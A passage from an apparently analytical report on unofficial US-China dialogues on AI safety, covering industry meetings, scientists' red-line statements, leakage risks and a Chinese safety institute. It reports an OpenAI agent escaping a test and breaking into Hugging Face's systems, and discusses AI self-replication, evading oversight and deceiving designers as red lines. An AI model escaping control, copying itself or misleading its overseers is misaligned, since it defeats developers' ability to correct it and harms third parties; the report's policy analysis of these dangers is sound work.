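The substance is close to what Hass and Kahl reported in April 2024, when the experts had already agreed that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. This is not evidence that the experts influenced the presidents, since the idea is common and nobody has described how it would have got from the dialogue to Shenzhen. The experts' unfinished work would still be useful if the governments wanted to turn Bessent's sentence into a rule, because they would need to agree on what counts as autonomy, how much human involvement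 is enough and how to investigate a failure. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

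## Company talks in Geneva and after

Most participants in the military dialogues were scholars or former officials. Two meetings in Geneva, in July and October 2023, also included staff of companies that build frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, and Cohere, a smaller Canadian one, sent scientists and policy experts. Their Chinese counterparts came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. The meetings were secret until the Financial Times reported them in January 2024.

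### The 2023 meetings

The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that specialises in conflict regions such as the Middle East, convened the talks, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*.

The American, British and Chinese governments knew about the talks in advance. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* reports that officials from all three were briefed beforehand, while Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024) reports that they supported the talks. Both accounts retell the Financial Times report and cite an unnamed negotiator, so "supported" may be a loose paraphrase of "briefed". The Chinese embassy in London told the Financial Times that China supports efforts to discuss AI governance, which is Beijing's general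 position, not an endorsement of these talks. Still, the Chinese participants worked for state-backed institutions and are unlikely to have gone twice if Beijing had objected.

The participants talked about misinformation, threats to social cohesion and other dangers of powerful AI, and about how to increase funding for safety research. They told the Financial Times that their ultimate goal was a scientific path to developing more advanced AI safely. They also discussed policy proposals connected with the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI that July and the British AI summit that November.

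The effect of the talks is hard to judge because the participants published nothing. Firstpost reports that the talks contributed to the discussions at the two official events. Asia Business Daily reports instead that the participants discussed proposals from those events in more detail, which would mean that the events influenced the talks. The first Geneva meeting took place in the same month as the Security Council session, so it had little time to influence that session. The October meeting could have influenced the British summit, but nobody has publicly identified a proposal that the summit took from it.

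In November 2023, weeks after the second meeting, Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI. The White House already knew about the Geneva talks, so ideas from them could have reached American officials, but no participant has publicly claimed that the talks led to the presidents' decision. The clearer achievement is that the meetings took place at all, when Beijing was refusing direct talks between the two armed forces and Washington was blocking sales of the advanced Nvidia chips that AI developers need.

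The large Chinese technology companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. One participant argued that international AI safety standards were impossible unless the people in the room agreed, and that others would follow if they did. But nobody in the room could decide what a major Chinese company would train, test or release. The scholars could explain Chinese policy and take ideas back to Beijing, which matters because the Chinese state regulates AI services closely, but they could not explain how ByteDance tests its models.

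None of the reports explains why the Chinese companies were absent. They may not have been invited, or they may have preferred to leave a sensitive subject to state institutions. Google DeepMind, one of the leading Western developers, did not attend either, although it received a briefing.

The participants planned further talks on how to align AI systems with the legal codes, norms and values of different societies. There is no public record of a third Shaikh Group meeting. The first two stayed secret for months, so later ones could have gone unnoticed, but the lack of any record in the almost three years since the Financial Times report suggests that the series ended or became very discreet. OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Tsinghua declined to comment on the report.

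### Business people in later dialogues

Baidu did join a different series, the AI dialogue with Americans organized by the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, a body close to the Foreign Ministry. The institute held the third meeting by video on 28 February 2025. Its notice, *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue* (2025), lists Liang Zhixiang, senior vice president of Baidu, and Mei Tao, founder of the AI company HiDream.ai, on the Chinese team. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary who was then on OpenAI's board, led the Americans.

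The institute did not name the other Americans, so it is unclear whether any of them worked for a frontier developer. It also published almost nothing about the substance of the talks, except that the two sides discussed current risks and proposed recommendations, agreed that the subject was important, and said they wanted to keep talking.

The National Committee on United States-China Relations publishes more about its dialogue on the digital economy, which it runs with the China-U.S. Green Fund. The eighth round took place in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025. *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025), the participants' consensus document, lists both delegations. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former US director of national intelligence, led eight Americans. The American business people came from private equity, venture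 capital, the insurer Chubb, a consultancy and a trade association for technology companies. Their Chinese counterparts included officers of the semiconductor and electronics industry associations and the chairman of two chip-related firms. Neither delegation included anyone from a frontier AI developer.

The two delegations agreed that they used the word "safety" differently when discussing AI. The Chinese word 安全 covers both safety and security, while Americans usually use "AI security" to mean weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and loss of control. The delegations therefore thought uniform standards were too ambitious for now. They proposed making test methods interoperable instead, so that each country could use the other's results.

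They wanted the two governments to start talks on AI safety and security with this as the focus. They also recommended a ban on cyberattacks against each other's AI data centres and critical infrastructure. The group, which included no frontier developers, called for "leading labs and AI safety experts" to hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control, sheltered from political pressure between the two countries. The delegations separately suggested a new dialogue on commercial uses of AI and adding AI companies to future talks.

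Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, during the dialogue and agreed to delay several of their trade measures. The delegations welcomed this as breathing space and hoped to link their work formally to official talks in 2026. Their consensus document records an agreement over TikTok that followed the dialogue, so it was finished after the presidents met and cannot have influenced them.

It is more plausible that the delegations influenced what came later, since in May 2026 the presidents agreed to official AI talks, about seven months after the delegations called for them. But many people were calling for such talks by then. The delegations' more distinctive ideas (interoperable tests and a truce over data centres) do not appear in the two governments' September 2026 announcement. The announcement included an incident channel, which the delegations had not proposed.

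### What companies can add

A think tank can recommend tests for dangerous abilities, but only the developer knows how its unreleased model performed on them. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who studied the prospects for an official dialogue, argued in September 2026 that much of the key expertise is in frontier labs, universities and safety organisations. He urged governments to draw on this expertise but make the decisions themselves.

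Test results are the most obvious thing to compare. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results were similar to his company's, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Similar results are more informative than a joint statement of concern because they give each side some evidence that the other is measuring the same dangers in a comparable way.

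Companies are also the first to learn about failures. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that acts on its own, escaped during a test and got into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Defenders contained it with help from an open model made by the Chinese company Z.ai (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said his team had tried closed American models first, but their safeguards blocked the defensive work, according to Roytburg (2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

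Engineers from OpenAI, Hugging Face and Z.ai could usefully discuss this. OpenAI's engineers know how the agent got out, Hugging Face's know what it did next, and Z.ai's might want to know why their model could help when others could not. Neither account mentions such a discussion.

Finally, the US government now intervenes in companies' decisions about releasing models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide, according to Fortune (2026). The administration separately asked OpenAI to limit a new system to vetted partners. An American company can still explain to a Chinese counterpart how it decides whether a model is ready, but it can no longer promise that it will make the release decision itself.

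### Laws and motives that limit the talks

US export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. Under the Export Administration Regulations, an American who shares controlled technology with a Chinese national has in most cases exported it to China, even if both are in California, and may need a licence to do so. Published information is exempt, so engineers can discuss a published paper freely but may have to consult a lawyer before explaining an unpublished method. The rules are stricter for organisations on the Entity List, to which the US government added Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in January 2025. A company that is unsure whether a testing method counts as controlled technology has good reason not to send its engineers to talks with Chinese companies.

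Competition law limits what rivals can agree on. The US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and China's Anti-Monopoly Law has a comparable ban. Comparing safety tests usually carries little legal risk, and companies regularly write technical standards together. A promise to delay products is riskier because it looks to a competition lawyer like an agreement to limit output, whatever the motive. Companies would probably need explicit permission from governments to agree on an international slowdown.

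Chinese participants have their own legal worries. China's secrecy law, revised in 2024, also protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if leaked, and officials have wide discretion over what counts. The Data Security Law restricts the export of "important data". Rules from 2021 forbid anyone who finds an undisclosed software flaw from passing it to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's maker. A Chinese engineer whose model found a new flaw in a widely used program therefore could not show it to OpenAI to demonstrate the model's abilities.

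Xiao, whose Tsinghua centre co-runs the military AI dialogue, adds that researchers fear good-faith technical talks will make it harder for them to travel later, or expose their companies to political and regulatory trouble. She therefore favours meeting online or in third countries. American companies have similar reasons for caution, since two Republican lawmakers have reportedly opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI.

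Even without these obstacles, companies may not want to share. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Both companies are American and the models were already on the market, so neither export controls nor Chinese law can explain why they didn't reach an agreement. If two rivals in the same city find this difficult, companies in San Francisco and Hangzhou will find it harder.

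Commercial interests also affect what companies propose. OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models and call for extensive testing and verification. Roytburg points out that a few well-funded companies can most easily meet such requirements. Many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download and would find some of these rules harder to follow. The American companies may sincerely believe the rules are necessary, but a Chinese competitor has an obvious reason to doubt it.

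### Could the talks leak capabilities?

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, describes two ways unofficial talks could damage national security. The first is "proliferation", or spreading knowledge of how to build AI with greater offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) abilities. The second is "unintended capabilities disclosure", where a rival learns how advanced a country's or company's AI already is, against the government's wishes.

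Safety knowledge can cause proliferation because it often makes models more useful. Training on human feedback, for example, makes a model easier to steer, which helps armies as well as hospitals. Participants may also disclose information to build trust or by accident. A rival that learns the AI in a power grid is fragile knows what to attack, and one that learns its opponent is weaker than it feared may act more boldly.

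It is less clear whether disclosure would speed up a race to build AI. Guest and Williams cite two mathematical models of such races. More disclosure makes the race more dangerous in the earlier model, but in the later one it does so only if a small lead greatly improves a developer's chance of winning.

To see how the two risks apply, suppose an American and a Chinese company want to compare how they test a model's ability to hack. Each gives its model a practice network, some tools and a goal, such as copying a protected file, and records how far the model gets. The testers also try to bring out the model's full ability with careful prompts or extra training, because a determined attacker would do the same.

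| What the companies might share | What a rival could gain | A safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and training that bring out hacking ability | A recipe for a better attacker (proliferation) | Discuss published methods only |
| Why an old test has become too easy | A good idea of how strong the newest model is (disclosure) | Compare tests on models already on the market |
| Security holes that the model found | Ways into real systems (proliferation) | Use invented networks and report real flaws to the software's maker |
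| Scores of an unreleased model | Its exact level (disclosure) | Share only with government consent |

Guest and Williams would mostly avoid these problems by choosing another subject. They advise rivals to compare tests for what they call evasive abilities, which would help a model escape human oversight, for example by copying itself to a server its developer doesn't control. It is hard to see how a government could use a model that evades all oversight as a weapon against a particular rival. They admit the same testing methods could help someone build more capable agents. They also recommend discussing governance, such as how much access outside auditors should have.

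This distinction was clearer in 2024. OpenAI's agent has since both escaped from its test and broken into another company's systems, so a realistic test of escape has to include some hacking. Secrecy is also growing. According to the Asia Society, a US executive order of June 2026 begins setting up a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities, though companies take part voluntarily. Staff who see classified results will be able to say much less at a seminar in Geneva.

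Some former US officials reply that safety talks also give the United States valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, July 2026). That is a good reason for Americans to attend, but an equally good reason for Beijing to send people who know little. If both governments reason this way, the talks will carry little risk but have little substance.

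A Track 2 dialogue that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in Singapore in April 2026 tested the leakage objection. A representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff for access to Mythos, the company's restricted model that excels at finding security holes, and Anthropic refused. News of the exchange alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council, and US officials told the New York Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*.

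A Chinese participant used one of these talks to seek a powerful cyber tool, which critics can cite as an argument against holding them. But nothing in the reports suggests that Anthropic gave anything away, and the White House learned what China wanted. The request was not unreasonable, since Anthropic was giving selected partners early access to Mythos so that they could repair their software, and Chinese banks have software to repair too. But anyone who can use the model to find and fix vulnerabilities can also use it to find ones to attack, so Anthropic could hardly have agreed.

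Some comparisons can be made without a meeting. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, by Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, analyses more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries to find subjects on which they already have common ground. Comparing published documents reveals nothing that isn't already public, but it cannot establish whether a company follows its own policy.

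### The disputes of 2026

The main dispute between American and Chinese AI companies is about distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the rivals OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect Chinese attempts to copy their models this way. Any industry dialogue would require them to meet the Chinese companies they were cooperating against.

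The dispute escalated in the summer, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model that came surprisingly close to the best American models. Officials and commentators in Washington argued over whether Chinese firms had achieved this by distilling American models. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's Ministry of Commerce accused the Americans of double standards and "AI hegemonism". A technical exchange with a company that might soon be under sanctions would be a legal risk for an American lab, as well as an embarrassment.

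There was distrust on the Chinese side too. China's national database of software flaws listed a flaw in Anthropic's Claude as a backdoor, meaning a hidden way into a system. Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. It had a commercial interest in the ban because it makes the competing Qwen models, but a large Chinese company also could not easily have ignored an official warning. Engineers from Anthropic and Alibaba might have been able to establish what the flaw was and whether it was deliberate, but there is no public sign that they spoke.

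On 30 August a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster criticised Anthropic and set conditions for the coming official talks, demanding proof that American AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The governments met three weeks later despite the criticism of Anthropic, with no public sign that Washington had offered such proof. Either Beijing never fully adopted the condition or it was willing to drop it.

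American companies have also tried to include China. Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S* reported that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposed in May a US-led international body that would include China and be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. On 4 June, Anthropic warned that AI might be able to design and train its own successors within two years, and called on the major labs to slow down or pause.

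Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public days before calling for a pause, at a valuation close to $1 trillion. The timing proves little about motive, because a company about to sell shares might want its rivals to pause, but its investors would hardly welcome a pause that applied to the company too.

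In mid-September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, American AI companies pushed for a global agreement to slow development of the most advanced AI. NPR reported that the idea "did not go over well in China". Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology who attended several Track 2 talks in Shanghai and Beijing that summer, told NPR that the two governments would do better to signal at a high level that they needed to tackle AI safety together.

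The suspicion is understandable, because a joint slowdown would preserve the leaders' lead, and in September 2026 the leaders were American. Kimmel warns that Beijing may regard proposals for large AI deals as a covert way to contain China's rise. Some of the firms now seeking Chinese companies' cooperation had also spent the preceding months accusing them of theft. A slowdown might still be in China's interest if the dangers are as serious as the American labs believe, but the labs were poorly placed to persuade Beijing of that.

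### Contact between labs in 2026

There is no public record of a private meeting in 2026 between staff of American and Chinese frontier developers. The closest case involves Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation that does not build frontier models. In October its staff briefed technical and other employees at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on China's approach to AI safety, according to a Politico report cited in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026). The group also met technology companies in New York and Washington. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted. Anthropic did not answer Politico's questions.

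The labs may well have attended the same larger gatherings. Kimmel reports that Concordia counts 12 unofficial dialogues on AI safety between China and the West. Many of these have no public list of attendees. Companies from both countries also signed the same safety pledges in Seoul in 2024. But neither signing the pledges nor attending a conference requires companies to exchange test results, and American and Chinese labs seem to learn about each other mainly from published papers, downloadable models and intermediaries.

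An intermediary like Concordia avoids several of the obstacles. It has no unreleased model to reveal and no product to delay. American engineers can also question it about Chinese research without meeting a competitor they suspect of copying them. It knows Chinese AI safety research well, but it cannot speak for DeepSeek or Alibaba. Kwan Yee Ng, who runs its international work, said the Americans were especially interested in whether China would slow down if the United States did. Concordia could tell them how people in China think about that question, but only the Chinese government and the companies could give an answer that OpenAI could act on.

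## Scientists' meetings on AI safety

Company staff from both countries have signed the same documents at meetings run by scientists. In Venice in September 2024, Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu, signed a statement that called AI safety a "global public good". The meeting was the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a Track 2 series on the dangers of advanced AI. Four scientists started the series in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science.

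The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from corporate AI labs, now convenes the series, according to the series' web page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Five meetings had taken place by April 2026. The last three, in Venice, Shanghai and London, fell between the official talks in Geneva and New York. Contact therefore continued, although the gaps between meetings grew from five or six months to nine or ten.

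### What the scientists asked for

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British AI summit. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from Russell's research centre at Berkeley, gives the statement and lists its 19 signatories. Four worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and HongJiang Zhang of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The group wanted governments to register powerful models, monitor large data centres and require independent audits. It also wanted leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. It recommended "red lines" that would force the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them, but did not say what the red lines should be.

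The Beijing meeting in March 2024 filled that gap. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm
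- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua. Zhipu's chief executive and the head of research at ByteDance, which had not taken part in the company talks in Geneva, also signed. They proposed that countries lose access to global markets unless an international audit found their AI rules adequate. But words such as "unduly" and "substantially" left it unclear exactly where each line lay.

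IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the scientists' meeting in Venice, proposes early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Models below a threshold would need only limited testing, while the developer of a model above it would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists that the design is safe. The signatories also called for research on verification, so that one state could check another's claims through independent audits, software records or mechanisms built into AI chips. Without such checks, neither Washington nor Beijing could safely rely on the other's promise to respect a red line.

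The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 concentrated on AI systems that deceive people. Hinton and 20 others signed its statement, according to Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025). They included Dan Hendrycks, who advises the American developer xAI, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found much of the text familiar, but noted that earlier statements had treated loss of control mostly as a future danger, while the Shanghai signatories wrote that "some AI systems today" were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' controls.

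In London in April 2026, the scientists turned to the misuse of AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives their statement in Chinese and English. The signatories expected that within a year, criminals and terrorists with very few resources would gain some cyberattack abilities that only states had possessed, and that biological misuse would follow more slowly. They wrote that the United States and China in particular had a responsibility to coordinate. They also wanted a legal compact, instead of voluntary promises, under which governments and developers would set thresholds of cyber ability that trigger tests before release and sometimes a delay.

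They considered delays especially important for powerful models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall such a model. Such delays would be awkward for China's open-model developers. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that Fu Ying defended open models against Bengio's warnings in February 2025. Yao and Zhang still signed in London, according to *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (Tsinghua IIIS, 2026), so the statement does not simply reflect Chinese commercial interests.

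The London meeting ended five days before the US Treasury announced that AI would be on the agenda of the Beijing summit. Bessent later said the official talks were meant to keep powerful models from non-state actors, which was also the scientists' main concern. Alarm over Mythos probably explains the shared concern, since the scientists also wrote of frontier models that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Tsinghua published the scientists' text on 27 May, after the summit, and there is no public sign that the Treasury saw it earlier.

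### The Singapore conference

In April 2025, a year before the London meeting, Singapore hosted a scientific conference on AI safety with a more modest aim. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), sets out research priorities for scientists from different parts of the world. It sorts these priorities into three groups: how to assess an AI system's risks, how to build a trustworthy system, and how to monitor and control it after release.

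This agenda avoided subjects on which one country's gain is the other's loss, such as China's access to advanced chips. Better ways to detect malfunctioning models help any country that uses AI, so the participants could discuss them without first settling who should lead in AI or who may buy which chips. However, a list of research priorities does not oblige anyone to do the research or share the results.

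Singapore was a suitable host because it works with both sides. It belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes that the United States convened without China. The network used a Singaporean testing platform in a pilot exercise, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. Singapore has also worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is on the US Entity List, to search models for weaknesses. A scientist from either country could attend without appearing to side with the other. Singapore also has no company competing at the frontier of AI, so neither side had much reason to suspect that the agenda protected one.

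Singapore also had ties to the people involved through the head of its AI safety institute and a senior official of its digital regulator, who had both signed the Venice statement seven months earlier. It is hard to say how much the neutral location mattered, since foreign scientists also travelled to Beijing and Shanghai for IDAIS.

### How organisers choose topics

The topics of IDAIS meetings have mostly followed developments in AI. The Beijing signatories promised to extend their list of red lines as AI developed, and later meetings discussed deception and cyberattacks as evidence of each accumulated. The scientists draft their statements quickly. In Venice, they based the text on the first day's sessions on early warning, safety institutes and verification, and presented it to a group of policymakers on the second day.

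Organisers can also look for subjects on which the two countries already agree. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, did this with 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, mostly laws, standards, policies and company papers from 2023 or later. They read each document line by line in its original language and sorted 430 passages by the risk or form of regulation discussed. They rated the overlap on a topic as strong if nearly all the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of it pointed to different views. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

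Overlap was strong on fairly uncontroversial topics: making AI reliable, telling users how a system works, consulting the people affected and using AI itself to improve safety. It was weak on privacy, legal liability, disclosure of information, risk assessments and controls on inputs such as data and computing power.

Documents from both countries mention dangerous abilities, including those related to chemical and biological weapons, but treat them differently. A Chinese state-linked think tank tested whether models would discuss hazardous chemicals, which it listed with gambling and pornography as forbidden content. The Biden administration wanted to know whether AI made chemical and biological weapons easier to build than the internet already did. The American documents mention AI escaping human control, a central concern at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), far more often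 than the Chinese ones.

The study's American sample is dated because 161 of its 189 passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The researchers also resolved disagreements about ratings by discussion and did not measure how often they had disagreed. They acknowledge that dialogue is not always most valuable on topics where the two countries already agree. A meeting about reliable products would be easy to hold but would do little about the dangers that led the scientists to start meeting.

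Perhaps for this reason, the researchers recommended harder topics as well as the easiest ones. They wanted officials to discuss tests for dangerous abilities and ways to keep advanced AI from non-state actors, and wanted scientists to discuss how AI could improve safety.

Bucknall and colleagues instead asked which safety research rivals could share at an acceptable risk. They looked for four dangers: the work might advance AI everywhere, help the rival in particular, reveal other secrets, or give a partner a chance to do harm. The table summarises their main considerations in four areas of research.

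| Area | Why rivals might share it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | It can be limited to checking claims already made, such as how much computing power a developer used | A partner hides a way to cheat, or inspectors learn about a data centre's security |
| Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | They mostly write down what both sides know | Governments push standards that favour their own companies |
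| Infrastructure, such as shared computers for research | Shared tools save money and make results comparable | A partner misuses the computers or plants a backdoor |
| Evaluations | Each country can build on the other's tests | Methods that reveal a model's full ability also help to improve it |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation. They consider shared tests harder because they could leak capabilities, although tests for false or biased content would be fairly safe. The London statement is consistent with this advice. Its signatories asked leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test models for cyber and biological risks, and did not propose joint testing.

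Much of this advice comes from people who run or attend the dialogues. Saad Siddiqui works at the Safe AI Forum and contributed to both studies, while Bengio and Robert Trager of Oxford, both IDAIS signatories, helped to write the second. Fynn Heide, who now leads the forum, also co-wrote an early guide for organisers, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023). Their list of suitable topics would be more convincing if a sceptic of such talks had also arrived at it.

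### From the dialogues to a Chinese institute

The clearest result of these contacts on the Chinese side is the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its founders launched it in February 2025, alongside the Paris AI summit, as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Singer and colleagues, who conducted dozens of interviews about its origins, single out Yao, Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi as important in building it. All four had signed the Beijing and Venice statements.

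The association's launch document also borrows from those statements. The scientists had asked in Beijing for ways to stem the "distribution and operation of dangerous models". The launch document calls for the ability to curb their "proliferation and operation", and its Chinese version uses the ordinary word for distribution where the English has "proliferation". It also calls for scientific agreement on red lines and for early-warning thresholds, the terms used in Beijing and Venice. Independent invention is unlikely, given how specific the wording is and how many of the same people were involved.

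The borrowing was selective, however, and the launch document omits compulsory registration of models, audits and a fixed share of research spending for safety. The borrowing also does not prove that the Chinese government adopted the scientists' ideas, because the scientists were largely quoting themselves.

The dialogues were also only one influence on the founders. According to Singer and colleagues, some Chinese experts wanted a national institute after Britain and the United States both announced theirs at the British summit in November 2023. Max Tegmark, an American physicist and Ditchley signatory, raised the idea at a conference in Beijing in June 2024, and several Chinese panellists welcomed it. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then appeared to compete for the role. By forming a network of existing institutions, the government avoided having to choose between them.

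The association's standing with the government was unclear at first. Fu Ying wrote that it had government support, and Singer and colleagues found its leaders' claims of such support credible but could not establish which ministry provided it. They guessed that it might be the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. In July 2025 an official from that commission said publicly that institutions had founded the association "with the support of the government". Concordia AI calls this the first confirmation by an official.

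Support for the Chinese association did not visibly bring resources. The British institute started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 staff, whereas Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research teams or budget at the association. Its website seemed to be only in English. They concluded that Beijing mainly wanted a seat in international discussions and that its priority at home was economic growth. The association's name also suggests this, since "safety" comes before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

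Singer and colleagues proposed the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 as an early test of the association's influence. The result was mixed. The association ran the conference's first plenary session on safety and presented updated safety commitments, which added a promise to take part in international dialogues. Five more companies had signed, for a total of 22. But the commitments were still voluntary and did not define the "frontier" risks that companies were supposed to prevent.

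### Concordia AI's part

Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that later briefed OpenAI's staff, connects many of these people and projects. Its head, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement. In July 2025 Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab published a framework for managing severe risks, with red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers such as cyberattacks, self-replication and deception. Researchers then applied the framework to 18 leading models. The dialogues may have influenced the framework, since two scientists from the lab had signed the Venice statement, but it also resembles the safety policies that Western developers had already published.

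Concordia AI is also one of the main English-language sources on AI safety in China. Siddiqui and colleagues, for example, used its 2023 report to find Chinese documents. Concordia AI is careful in its newsletter to say what remains unclear, but it often covers events it attended or hosted, and it has an interest in foreigners believing that China takes AI safety seriously.

### What reached the government in Beijing

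Scientists took their statements to Chinese officials. The organisers report that in Beijing senior officials "expressed enthusiasm" for the red lines, and that the scientists met officials again after the Shanghai dialogue. On 24 July 2025, Hinton met Chen Jining, the Communist Party's secretary in Shanghai and a member of its 24-person Politburo. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) confirms the meeting but presents Hinton as a guest of the World AI Conference. The official accounts don't specify which dangers the two men discussed.

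In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the organisers' release after the Venice meeting, Ya-Qin Zhang says that many governments, including China's, have used the meetings' statements as a "critical and credible source" for policies and regulations. Zhang, who helped to found the series, names no such policy. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a Chinese standard on generative AI mentioned chemical and biological weapons in 2024 but that a later draft left them out, which is some evidence against Zhang's claim.

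Beijing began to speak more openly about severe risks. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI and called for risk-warning and emergency-response systems. Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed it, is not among the signatories that IDAIS lists. In July 2026 Xi made his first known public reference to losing control of AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among China specialists published at Stanford. The specialists doubted that he meant what Western safety researchers mean, because Party writing also uses "human control" to mean preserving human judgement and power in society.

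Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control is older than the dialogues. A Chinese government advisory committee chaired by Xue Lan included it in a set of ethical norms in 2021. Some of the Chinese signatories were therefore pressing their government on this before IDAIS existed, and would probably have continued without it.

IDAIS and related meetings are more likely to have laid the groundwork for the AI incident channel. In 2024, the Venice signatories asked national authorities to agree on incident reporting and joint plans for severe incidents. In July 2025, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and three other institutes held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Fu Ying, who signed in Venice, leads the Tsinghua centre. Its deputy director, Xiao Qian, publicly proposed communication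 on AI incidents in May 2026.

Experts were therefore working on the problem well before the Treasury put AI on the summit agenda, which weakens the suspicion that Xiao was only following the governments' lead. But under the workshop's rules, participants could not reveal who said what, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone there proposed a direct line between the governments. No public evidence connects these meetings with the American proposal in New York.

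### Do the signatories speak for anyone else?

One objection is that the signatories agree because they were already worried about AI when they accepted the invitation. In Venice, they wrote that "experts agree" that AI matching human intelligence is likely within decades, but a meeting of invited scientists cannot show what experts in general believe. Singer and colleagues describe the Chinese association as holding a minority position in a policy debate dominated by development and competitiveness, so an American who took the joint statements as the Chinese view of AI would be badly misled.

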